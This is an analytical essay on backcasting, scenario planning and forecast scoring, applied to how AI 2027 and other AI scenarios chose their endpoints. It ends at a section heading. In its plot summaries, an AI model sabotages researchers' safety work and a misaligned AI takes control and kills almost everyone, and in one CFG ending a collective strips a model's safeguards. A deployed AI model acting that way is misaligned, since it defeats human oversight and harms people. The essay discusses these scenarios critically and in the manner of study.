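# Backcasting from chosen endpoints and the reliability of detailed AI scenarios

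## Backcasting, scenario planning and probabilistic forecasting

Backcasting is a planning method in which people choose a future state, then work backward to find the steps that would lead to it from the present. It grew out of energy policy in the 1970s, when some analysts had little faith in forecasts of how much fuel a country would use and wanted to know how it could use much less. Scenario planning and probabilistic forecasting are related methods. In scenario planning, an organisation develops several contrasting futures and tests its decisions against each, usually without assigning them probabilities. In probabilistic forecasting, a forecaster states the probability that a defined event will happen by a defined date, and others can score the forecast once the date has passed.

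These methods matter to arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) because some of the best-known accounts of its future, including *AI 2027*, are stories that describe dated events month by month up to an ending. Such a story can make a reader much more confident in the ending than a bare claim would. Does the detail add evidence for the ending, or does it only make readers believe it more?

In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) sort studies of the future by what their users need to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. Forecasters mostly work on the first question, scenario planners on the second, and backcasters on the third. A single study can mix these aims, and readers may mistake a careful account of what can happen for a forecast.

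### From soft energy paths to energy backcasting

Energy planners in the mid-1970s mostly extrapolated from past demand, which had risen quickly. They projected that it would keep rising and asked which large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants would meet it. In his 1976 article *Energy strategy the road not taken*, the American energy analyst Amory Lovins described an alternative "soft" path that relied on low demand and renewable sources. He argued that a country had to choose between the two paths, because committing to large plants might rule out the soft one.

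Lovins's reasoning about method has outlasted the dispute. Mander, Bows and colleagues (2008) explain in *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I*, their study of British energy, that he saw future energy demand as the result of present policy. If that is right, a planner who forecasts demand and then builds for it treats demand as fixed when policy-makers are deciding it. Lovins thought it more useful to choose an objective and work backwards from it.

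John Robinson, working in Canada, gave backcasting its name in *Energy backcasting* (1982). He credited Lovins with the underlying idea, as Damsø, Christensen and Kjær note in *Back to the Future* (2014). Robinson's *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict* (1990) extended the method from energy to environmental and development problems, over horizons of 20 to 100 years.

The recipe has six steps in Damsø and colleagues' listing. Geurs and van Wee (2004), in *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, use a version with seven, and their study of Dutch transport shows what each one involves:

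1. Determine the objectives. The study asked what environmentally sustainable transport would look like across the whole of the Netherlands in 2030.
2. Specify goals and targets, in numbers where possible. Carbon dioxide emissions had to fall 80% below their 1990 level, and nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds 90%.
3. Describe the present system. Geurs and van Wee built a business-as-usual scenario that carried existing trends forward to 2030. The trends were unhelpful: car traffic grew by about a quarter during the 1990s.
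4. Specify the exogenous variables, meaning the conditions that the study takes from outside. These included economic growth of 2 to 2.5% a year and a population 14% larger in 2030 than in 1990.
5. Undertake the scenario analysis. Here the analyst constructs a future system that meets the targets, and reworks it until its parts are consistent.
6. Determine the implementation requirements, such as pricing, regulation, infrastructure and changes in behaviour. (This is the step missing from the six-step list.)
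7. Undertake the impact analysis. The analyst works out the social, economic and environmental effects, compares the results with the targets, and goes round again if they do not fit.

Geurs and van Wee concluded that the Netherlands could meet the targets only with much more technological development, stringent changes in behaviour and international changes in economic structure, and that the government would have to start soon. Backcasts typically produce a list of conditions like this one. The list includes no estimate of how likely the Dutch were to do any of these things, and the study would not be wrong if they did none of them and missed the targets.

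Robinson described backcasting as concerned with "how desirable futures can be attained" rather than with which futures are likely. His motive was partly political. Hughes (2011), in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, a review of scenario work since the Second World War, reports Robinson's complaint that modellers who present forecasts as objective obscure how far political choices can alter the outcome. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, base the method on a more practical reason, that people can deliberately bring about a future that current trends make improbable. A future's low probability is therefore no objection to backcasting from it, and may be the reason to do so.

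A good objection to a backcast would be that its path does not work. Damsø and colleagues' backcast for the Danish region of Zealand shows how to test this. In their endpoint, the region runs entirely on its own renewable energy in 2050. They projected that unrestrained demand would reach 187 petajoules a year, which exceeds the 129 petajoules of renewable resources they could quantify, so the endpoint would be infeasible. The efficiency measures they identified would cut demand to 75 petajoules, making the endpoint feasible on paper, before accounting for conversion losses and the timing of wind power. Anyone can check this arithmetic without judging whether Zealand will make the effort.

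Geurs and van Wee criticise Robinson's approach, and most backcasts before their own, for paying little attention to the order and timing of events between the base year and the target year. They add time-paths because, for example, replacing a whole stock of vehicles, ships and aircraft takes at least 15 to 30 years. The classic backcast thus describes its endpoint in detail but says rather little about the events leading to it, whereas a month-by-month AI story puts most of its detail into those events.

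### Kahn, Shell and the four-way grid

Scenario planning began as a way to study how a nuclear war might unfold. Herman Kahn worked at RAND, a research organisation that started in 1946 under exclusive contract to the US Air Force, and Hughes credits him with bringing the word "scenario" from the film industry into policy work. Because nobody had data on how a nuclear war would go, Kahn combined calculation with intuition to write out how one might begin and escalate. He wanted to find preparations that would save lives and diplomatic moves that would calm a crisis. In 1965 he arranged possible acts on an "escalation ladder" with seven stages and stressed that governments could climb down it as well as up.

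Two years later Kahn and Anthony Wiener defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that serve for "focusing attention on causal processes and decision points". The definition does not include likelihood. Their scenarios were meant to show readers where one event might cause another and where someone would have a choice.

The oil company Shell turned this into a business method. Oil had been cheap and steady for decades, and managers across the industry invested as if it would stay that way. In 1972 a team under Pierre Wack presented Shell's senior management with scenarios that broke with this assumption. According to Hughes, the team estimated reserves and demand, and its members also played the parts of the main actors to see what each would want. They compared the exporting countries on two counts: how much oil each had, and how far each could put more oil revenue to use. No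 country scored high on both. The states with plenty of oil to spare had little reason to pump more of it, so unless the importing countries cut their consumption together, a squeeze on supply was close to certain. (The oil shock of 1973 made the exercise famous.)

Wack distinguished the predetermined elements of the future, which follow from events already under way and stay the same in every scenario, from the uncertain ones, which vary. So the founding example of scenario planning, a method with a reputation for avoiding prediction, contained a strong prediction. Hughes attributes Wack's confidence to the narrowness of the problem, which covered a single market over a short period and involved actors whose motives Wack could treat as known and constant. He warns that scenarios about whole societies over decades lack that advantage.

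The grid that many people now associate with scenario planning came later. Hughes traces it to the Global Business Network, an American consultancy. The planner lists what is uncertain, picks two uncertainties that matter a great deal, takes each to two extremes and crosses them. Each of the four corners then gets its own story. The British government's Foresight programme crossed social values with the way in which power is spread among places, as Mander and colleagues describe, and gave the corners these names:

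| | Consumerist values | Community values |
|---|---|---|
| **Interdependent governance** | World Markets | Global Sustainability |
| **Autonomous governance** | Provincial Enterprise | Local Stewardship |

An energy ministry could then test a proposed power station against all four scenarios and see in which ones it would regret the investment. The scenario grid doesn't include probabilities, so a user who assigns 25% to each corner is adding an assumption that the planners did not make.

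Mander and colleagues are fairly critical of this version. The axes bundle several variables together, and their ends are not true opposites, since one person can hold consumerist and community values at once. Each corner also describes a single way of organising life, while real countries contain all of them side by side. Because so many British energy studies reused the same four worlds, people outside the process could easily suppose that these worlds, which came from one choice of axes, were the full range of credible futures.

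Four contrasting scenarios cannot all come true, so counting how many do is a poor way to judge the set. Scenario planners usually defend their method by its effect on decisions. A review by the European Environment Agency found little compelling evidence for the larger of these claims, although the limited research available suggested some gains in robust decision-making and individual learning.

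### Forecasts that someone can score

Weather forecasters faced the problem of scoring uncertain predictions long before AI forecasters did. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that single day is not enough to show that the forecast was wrong. In 1950 Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, published a rule for scoring such forecasts.

The rule needs a question with a clear answer. "Oil will become expensive" will not do, because people can argue forever about what counts as expensive. "Brent crude will close above $100 a barrel on at least one trading day before 1 January 2030" will do, since two people who disagree about everything else can look up the price. The forecaster attaches a probability *p*. Once the date has passed, the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the Brier score for that forecast is

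(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. (Brier's own formula also counts the error on the event's not happening, which doubles the figures, so some published scores run from 0 to 2.)

Suppose a forecaster answers three questions. She gives 80% to an event that happens, so her penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. She gives 30% and 60% to two events that do not happen, so her penalties are 0.09 and 0.36. Her average penalty is 0.49 ÷ 3, or about 0.16. That is better than the 0.25 she would have received by answering 50% to everything, but three questions are far too few to show skill.

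Because the score squares the error, a forecaster can expect her best score when she reports the probability she believes. If she believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where lower is better. Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when *p* = *q*. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she reports 70%, and 0.30 if she claims to be certain it will happen.

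Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration is useful, but a forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose six of 20 questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A second forecaster gives 10% to ten of the questions, one of which turns out "yes", and 50% to the other ten, five of which do. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but scores 0.17 because these forecasts partly separate the likely events from the unlikely ones.

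All this depends on having many questions with known answers. A forecast of a unique event in 2040 can't be scored until 2040, and even then it provides only one data point. A probability alone is also not much help to someone who has to act, because it doesn't show how the event would happen or where anyone could intervene. Stories appeal to people in large part because they include those details.

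### The strict and loose senses of backcasting

People now use "backcasting" for more than Robinson's procedure. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) say in their survey of the field, *Consolidating backcasting*, that the term has no standard meaning. In the strict sense, a backcast starts from a desired endpoint and is meant to produce a plan for reaching it. In the loose sense, it is any story that an author works back from a fixed endpoint, including an endpoint that everyone fears.

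A planner can also backcast from a feared outcome, by looking for a step that the disaster needs and that somebody could block. But it is easier to slip from planning into prediction with a disaster than with a transport target. An 80% cut in Dutch emissions is clearly a goal, while a dated account of a catastrophe reads very much like a forecast. Kishita and colleagues place backcasting wholly outside predictive scenarios, arguing that prediction needs some stability in the system under study and that people backcast when they want to change the system. Geurs and van Wee, drawing on the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg, would judge backcasts mainly as a way of discovering ideas rather than showing that they are true.

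A scenario's value as evidence depends on whether its author had a preselected endpoint, meaning an ending (or the date of one) settled before the path to it. The author of a forward-written scenario fixes no ending in advance and asks at each step what would happen next. Wilson and colleagues observe that some backcasters work back from the end, while others start from the present and write forward with the end in mind. A scenario with a preselected endpoint can therefore look identical in print to a forward-written one.

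If the author fixed the ending in advance, the fact that the story reaches it is not evidence about how likely that ending is. As in Zealand, the path may still provide evidence about feasibility. For instance, the reader may learn that it needs no impossible step, or that it needs five governments to make serious mistakes in the same year. A story written forward from the present seems to provide better evidence about likelihood, but how much better is unclear because its author also chose every step.

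| Method | Takes as given | Produces | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backcasting | A future state that someone wants or, in the loose sense, fears | A path to that state and a list of what the path requires | A required step proves impossible, or people meet every requirement and the state still does not follow |
| Scenario planning | Predetermined elements, plus a few uncertainties to vary | Several contrasting stories, and a decision tested against each | An important future falls outside the set, a "predetermined" element fails to appear, or decisions get no better |
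| Probabilistic forecasting | A defined event, a date and a rule for settling the answer | A probability | Over many questions, events occur much more or less often than stated, or the forecaster scores worse than a simple baseline |

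## How AI scenarios are written and where their endpoints come from

A reader usually has to learn how a scenario was written to know whether its ending came first. The writers of the best-known AI scenarios have described their methods at length in footnotes, interviews and blog comments. They had reasons to describe those methods favorably, and some were speaking more than a year later. But several of their statements are easier to believe because they are awkward for the writers themselves.

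### A story with two endings

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents are clumsy in mid-2025, but by early 2026 they speed up its algorithmic progress by 50%. China steals the company's best model in early 2027. Over the rest of that year, the AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. Before they surpass humans at every task, researchers notice signs that the newest model is sabotaging their safety work. Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain presses on with misaligned AI, which has goals its developers did not intend. People hand it more and more control, and in 2030 it kills almost all of them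 with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few extra months and switches to a safer way of building AI, and its systems turn out to be aligned.

### Writing forward, twice

The authors say they wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each following period in turn until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and did it all again. They add that they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending".

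Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author, had used this method before. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on. He meant to continue until the story reached singularity, extinction, utopia or something similar, but published only the years up to 2026. In AI Futures Project's launch post for *AI 2027*, he admits that he "chickened out" of the rest and presents the new scenario as the continuation.

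Kokotajlo described the second project in more detail to the journalist Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. The team started at the end of 2024 and worked forward. When it got to 2027, where events become very strange, it stopped writing and ran war games, in which people play the main actors. The team counts about 25 such exercises in all. It considered turning one of the games into the scenario, but decided to write its own and borrow ideas from them. In one game, the players had their AI systems invent a reliable lie detector. Governments could then check whether the other side meant to keep a treaty, and a president could test his officials' loyalty, which in the game led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says that nobody on the team had been thinking about lie detectors until then. The games could therefore surprise the team, as they should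 if the endpoint is not chosen in advance.

More than 100 people commented on the draft, most of them in a round at the end of December 2024. Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote it several times to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo says that the events were the team's best guess and that Alexander worked on how they were told. If so, the readability of *AI 2027* was added separately from the forecast and is no guide to how likely the scenario is.

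Writing forward still leaves the author with many choices, such as how many unlikely events to include. Lifland discussed this choice with Filan in August 2026, in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP. A story that follows the most likely event at each step would be much too calm. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, for example, the story would leave it out every month, although the chance of its happening at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. The team therefore tried to include a reasonable number of improbable events, without ever working out exactly what it was optimising for, and Lifland suspects that it included too few.

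People who write a scenario forward from the present decide partly by intuition how eventful the future should be, so the scenario is neither the most probable history nor a random draw from their beliefs about what could happen.

Lifland said the team tried to depict what it thought most likely on the biggest questions, including whether AI would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved. It then filled in details that it knew to be improbable. For the AI systems' eventual goals, the team listed several hypotheses and put its favourite into the story, though Lifland recalled giving it a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

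This matters a great deal for the race ending, which depends on the AI being misaligned. The authors expected misalignment before they wrote the scene where someone discovers it. They may well have aimed at no particular ending and still been very likely to reach this one. A team that expected alignment to be easy could have followed the same procedure just as honestly and reached a good ending.

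Kokotajlo answers that writing a scenario forward can change the writer's mind. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that an author sometimes writes out a possibility and finds that each step makes sense, and sometimes finds plot holes that nobody can fix. That seems right, and it is the best reason to take the method seriously as a way of thinking. But how much weight a reader should give it depends on how often drafts fail. The clearest failure that Kokotajlo and his coauthors report from *AI 2027* came when they were trying to write a happy ending.

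### The ending they aimed at

The authors wrote the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* after the race ending, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in the footnotes that this was harder, since "unlike with the first ending" they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. The slowdown ending is a backcast because the authors knew how it had to end and went through several versions to get there.

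Lifland told Filan that the team tried for a while to write a more robust version, in which things would go well even if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. They could not produce one that seemed realistic, because the extra time required geopolitical assumptions they found very hard to make. In the published version, OpenBrain has only a few months' lead, cannot test its methods properly, and is lucky that they work.

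The failed attempts are evidence about feasibility, as the energy arithmetic was in the backcast for Zealand. They are weaker evidence because anyone can check the arithmetic, whereas here a handful of people with similar views judged whether a plot was convincing. But they suggest that, given the team's assumptions about rivalry between the United States and China, a long and safe pause is hard to arrange late in the race.

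The race ending came more easily, but I think that is at most weak evidence that this ending is probable. An ending may come easily because events really do lead there, or because the writers have spent years thinking about that sort of ending.

Lifland also said the team wrote two endings partly because it worried that, with only one, readers would think the team was more confident than it was.

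### Why the year stayed 2027

The date has a much clearer history than the ending, because the authors kept a record of their forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that AGI exists.

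| | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024, when the later draft went out for comment | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |

The team based the story's timeline on Kokotajlo's forecast. Lifland did most of the work on the first draft, so he was writing about a year 11 years earlier than his own median forecast.

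In February 2025, two months before publication, lead author Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028. His main reason was an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing for the timelines forecast meant to accompany the story. He now thought the story's date was a little early, but the date stayed the same.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says that the authors kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, the single year he thought most likely, "and because it would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo wrote in the comments under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that it was too late to move the whole story back a year. Lifland told Filan that shifting the story to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have meant a lot of rewriting.

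The year is therefore a preselected endpoint, though a fairly innocent one, because 2027 was Kokotajlo's own forecast and not a year he picked to make a point. The team built a detailed path to that year, and by the time he changed his mind, revising the path would have taken too much work.

If the authors chose 2027 first and then paced the events of 2025 and 2026 to lead up to it, the smoothness of the lead-up is not evidence for 2027, because with more time they would have written an equally smooth path to 2028.

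The scenario came with long supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals and security. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander says that these turn it from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". But Lifland told Filan that only the computing forecasts were done early, with their numbers put more or less directly into the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and served mainly to explain the team's reasoning, although the takeoff work affected the spacing of some milestones. The research therefore supports the computing figures more directly than it supports the year in the title. Still, Kokotajlo has said that the team would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had convinced them that 2027 was implausible.

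The authors' main defence is that they were open about all this. In a footnote to the original version, they said that their medians were somewhat later than the story's date and that the story depicted "something like our mode". They added a plainer statement to the foreword in November 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say the team's medians at publication ranged from 2028 to 2035. One co-author has argued that the modal year is a fine choice as long as it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors say what they are doing.

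This seems sufficient to defend their honesty, but it defends the presentation less well, since the year was in the title and the qualification was in a footnote. *Broad timelines*, a 2026 essay on planning under uncertainty, describes *AI 2027* as an illustrative early scenario that many media outlets reported as a sharp prediction. Alexander had suggested at the launch that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", and making that the headline would probably have reduced the confusion.

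### Was superintelligence ever in doubt?

Inference Magazine's reviewer thinks *AI 2027* reads like "a backwards rationalisation for how a singularity could happen". The reviewer also expects rapid progress and agrees that AI will eventually automate AI research, but disagrees mostly about how much superhuman coders would speed that research up. In the scenario, AI research goes five times faster once OpenBrain has them. The reviewer would guess between 20% faster and three times faster, because they think researchers mainly lack computing power for experiments.

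That may be a good objection to the step, but it can't show that the authors wrote the steps in reverse, because people can make optimistic assumptions when writing in either order.

The charge is stronger against the story's subject than against its ending. Lifland told Filan that the team wanted a realistic scenario "for AGI and superintelligence", because other people talked about AI takeover without working out what it would look like. A draft in which progress stalled in 2027 would not have met that aim, however plausible each month was. So superintelligence had to arrive, its date came from Kokotajlo's forecast, and the team's claim to have had no ending in mind applies only to what happened afterwards.

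### Endings from nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a quite different method. According to CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, its researchers began in August 2024 with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI, and cut them to nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed on binding limits on AI development.

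Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The researchers went through pairs and triplets of answers and discarded combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they thought an AI arms race between the United States and China was unrealistic without automated AI research, and ruling out that pair removes 128 of the 512 sets. They grouped the remaining sets into about ten types of future and only then drafted each one year by year.

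CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control the most advanced AI, much as in the four-way grids of older scenario planning. In "Plateau", a leading company bets on one last enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors pull out, and people carry on using cheap, modest AI. In the other, the run works, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, a research collective breaks its safeguards, and hackers use the unrestricted versions to launch a wave of attacks.

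The CFG researchers chose the main features of each world before they wrote the path to it, so these endpoints are preselected too. The final events were less fixed. The arms-race scenario originally ended in acute conflict, but outside experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so CFG published both endings.

Preselection does little harm here because CFG doesn't use the paths to argue that any ending is likely. It considered giving probabilities and decided not to. The number of bad endings in the set isn't a forecast either, since CFG left out any future with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because policymakers have more need to prepare for misuse.

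The CFG set is also not a fully independent check on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 20 experts CFG consulted, and CFG based its estimates of the largest feasible training runs partly on the computing forecast for *AI 2027*. If CFG's fastest scenario resembles OpenBrain's story, that is partly because the same people contributed to both.

### A scale of preselection

These works differ in how much their authors had decided before they began working out the path to the endpoint. AI Futures Project decided the most in advance for *AI 2040*, in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction.

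| Position on the scale | Settled before the path | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-written | The starting point | Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* |
| Fixed date | The arrival of superintelligence and its year | *AI 2027*, race ending |
| Fixed type of world | The main features of the future, with the last events open to revision | CFG's five scenarios and ten endings |
| Fixed ending | The outcome | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending; AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*; classic backcasts such as the Dutch transport study |

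Only one of the works was clearly written forward in time, and it never reached an ending. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029 but he stopped at 2026, so he did not have to write the part where a preselected endpoint would have mattered most.

With some scenarios, it is hard to tell whether the writer chose the ending first. In the jasmi.news interview, Kokotajlo praises Rudolf Laine's *The History of the Future* for going year by year from the present and covering politics, ordinary life and the technology together. But Laine could have written the same text with his ending already chosen.

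## What probability theory says about detailed stories

Two rules of probability apply to a detailed story, whether or not its author chose the ending first. The first, the conjunction rule, is that two things together can never be more probable than either alone. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, misaligned AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. That outcome can't be more probable than misaligned AI killing almost everyone by some means in some year, because every future that fits the first description also fits the second.

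The chain rule gives the cost of each added detail. For a story with steps A₁ to Aₙ,

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". The reader has to judge each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. If a story has ten steps and each has a probability of 0.9 on that assumption, the whole story has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. At 0.8 per step, it has about 0.11. So a reader can agree that every step is likely and still be right to expect that the story won't happen. For a ten-step story to be as likely as not, each step needs about 0.93.

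### Two warnings from Yudkowsky

People often get this wrong in experiments. In *Burdensome Details*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) applies the rule to futurism, advising readers to feel each detail as a burden and ask how the author knows it. If someone describes a nanotechnological war that begins when China rejects an arms-control agreement, he asks how they know it will be China. He also warns that evidence for one claim does not necessarily support others bundled with it. For example, evidence that universes replicate is not evidence that they do so through black holes that advanced civilisations manufacture, even if a speaker presents both claims as one story.

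Yudkowsky quantifies this burden by measuring the "absurdity" of a claim in bits, where each bit halves the probability. In his example, a reader in the 1980s might assign four bits (1 in 16) to Ronald Reagan supporting unwed mothers and one bit (1 in 2) to his cutting aid to local governments. Together, the two claims have five bits of absurdity, or a probability of 1 in 32.

That sum is right only if the two claims are independent. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Reagan might have supported unwed mothers as part of a deal that got him his cuts. If the cuts were 90% likely given the support, they would add only 0.15 bits, and the pair would have a probability of about 5.6%, not 3.1%. The pair still can't be more probable than the support alone. But a detail that nearly follows from the rest of the story lowers its probability very little, and good scenario writers try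 to choose such details.

Yudkowsky later warned about the opposite mistake, which he first called the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" and then the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies, and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

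Silver may well have been right to start with a low estimate. If Arbital is right, his error was treating the last two stages as though Trump would reach them looking as weak as he had in August. A candidate who has won the early contests is probably stronger than forecasters thought, and a forecaster has to estimate the later stages as if he already knew that. Arbital adds that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing more stages. Some stages may also be optional. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a fight at the convention.

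An invented example shows how much correlation between steps can matter. Suppose AI progress is either generally easy or generally hard, with even odds. Each of ten steps succeeds with probability 0.98 if progress is easy and 0.62 if it is hard. Each step considered alone has a probability of 0.80, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.11. But the probability that all ten succeed is the average of 0.98¹⁰ and 0.62¹⁰, which is about 0.41. The chain rule gives the same answer if each step's probability is conditional on the earlier successes. These probabilities rise because each success is evidence that progress is easy. The second step has a probability of 0.84 given the first, and the tenth has a probability of 0.97 given the first nine.

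### A real ten-step estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated a probability of 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
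| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry greatly expands chip and power production | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
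| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", so they ask whether theirs is fair. They say they did condition each step on earlier ones. For instance, they assume that a world on its way to transformative AGI builds chip factories far faster than today's world does, but also has a higher risk of war, since a country that sees a rival about to overtake it may lash out. Correlation between steps can therefore lower the final probability as well as raise it.

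The individual estimates are more useful than their 0.4% total. The first five steps alone multiply to about 1.1%, so even a reader who rules out war, regulation and every other derailment would stay near 1%. The 16% for running costs lowers the total the most. It rests on a pessimistic hardware forecast and a very uncertain guess, anchored on the human brain, at how much computing an AGI needs. Someone who thinks 0.4% is far too low would probably do better to question that estimate than to object to multiplying in general.

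The steps also apply only to the question Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were answering. Cheap robots are necessary for AI that does nearly all human work, because the definition requires them, but they are not necessary for every kind of catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that an AI would need to design a lethal virus only once, so its running cost would hardly matter. Their 0.4% is therefore not an estimate of the probability of the race ending in *AI 2027*.

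Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that people should not multiply the probabilities of stages at all. The chain rule, which multiplies probabilities that are each conditional on the earlier stages, is a theorem. A commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* jokingly calls the belief that the equation is false a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that people condition badly and avoid high probabilities. Kaufman responds in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, since Yudkowsky had called his estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case. Kaufman had specified in a footnote that each probability was conditional on the earlier ones, and he could think of no other route to revival that was worth counting. He admits that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times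 over. But he points out that businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete each stage of a purchase, and that this works better than guessing the total. Yudkowsky offered two failures, Silver's and Kaufman's, which is too few to show that the method usually fails.

People who think AI is dangerous can make the same error. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a dialogue in which a pessimist argues that two dozen things will change once AI surpasses humans, so safety methods are almost certain to fail on one of them. The optimist replies that if a claim with a probability of 0.9 is split into 24 parts and each is given 0.95, the product is only 0.29. Each part would need about 0.996 to recover 0.9, which sounds far too confident, so the parts are probably not independent.

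Yudkowsky's two warnings are compatible, although a partisan could easily use whichever suits the occasion. The first is against believing a whole story because parts of it are convincing, and the second is against rejecting an outcome after misjudging the probability of one route to it. The first is better supported because its core is a theorem.

### Many paths and one ending

Even a correct probability for a story may be lower than the probability of its ending, since other paths may lead to the same ending. Lifland told Filan that the *AI 2027* team thought human extinction was "overdetermined" once everyone had deferred to misaligned AI systems that ran everything. The biological weapon was just one mechanism. A reader who finds it far-fetched should lower the probability of that scene but barely change the probability of extinction.

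Misalignment is different, because this ending can't happen without it. The ending also can't happen unless people hand over control or lose it. When a reader doubts a detail, it helps to ask whether the ending could happen without it. If not, the ending can be no more probable than the detail.

A writer who chooses the likeliest step each time can also arrive at the less likely ending. Suppose governments might respond to a dangerous AI by racing (probability 0.4), signing a treaty (0.3) or seizing the laboratories (0.3), and only racing leads to disaster. A story that follows the most probable single path then ends in disaster, even though the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.6.

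Every exact history has a tiny probability, including the one that happens. An accurate account of the past two years, written in advance with names and months, would have looked absurdly specific. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay therefore argues that people who write detailed futures mostly mean "something like this will happen", and gives *Frankenstein* as an example. The novel had no chance of coming true as written, but it made the danger of reckless experiments vivid. The commenter also worries that some readers will mistake the fictional details for the actual claim.

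A fair test of a detailed story is the probability of the whole class of futures it illustrates. The author needs to say beforehand which features define that class, because almost any outcome can be called "something like this" afterwards. The features might be that AI automates AI research before 2030, that progress then speeds up sharply, that the resulting systems are misaligned, and that nobody stops them. This class includes many more futures than the published story, but the chain rule still applies. If each feature has a probability of 0.7 given the ones before it, the probability of all four is about 0.24.

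### When a story is evidence for its ending

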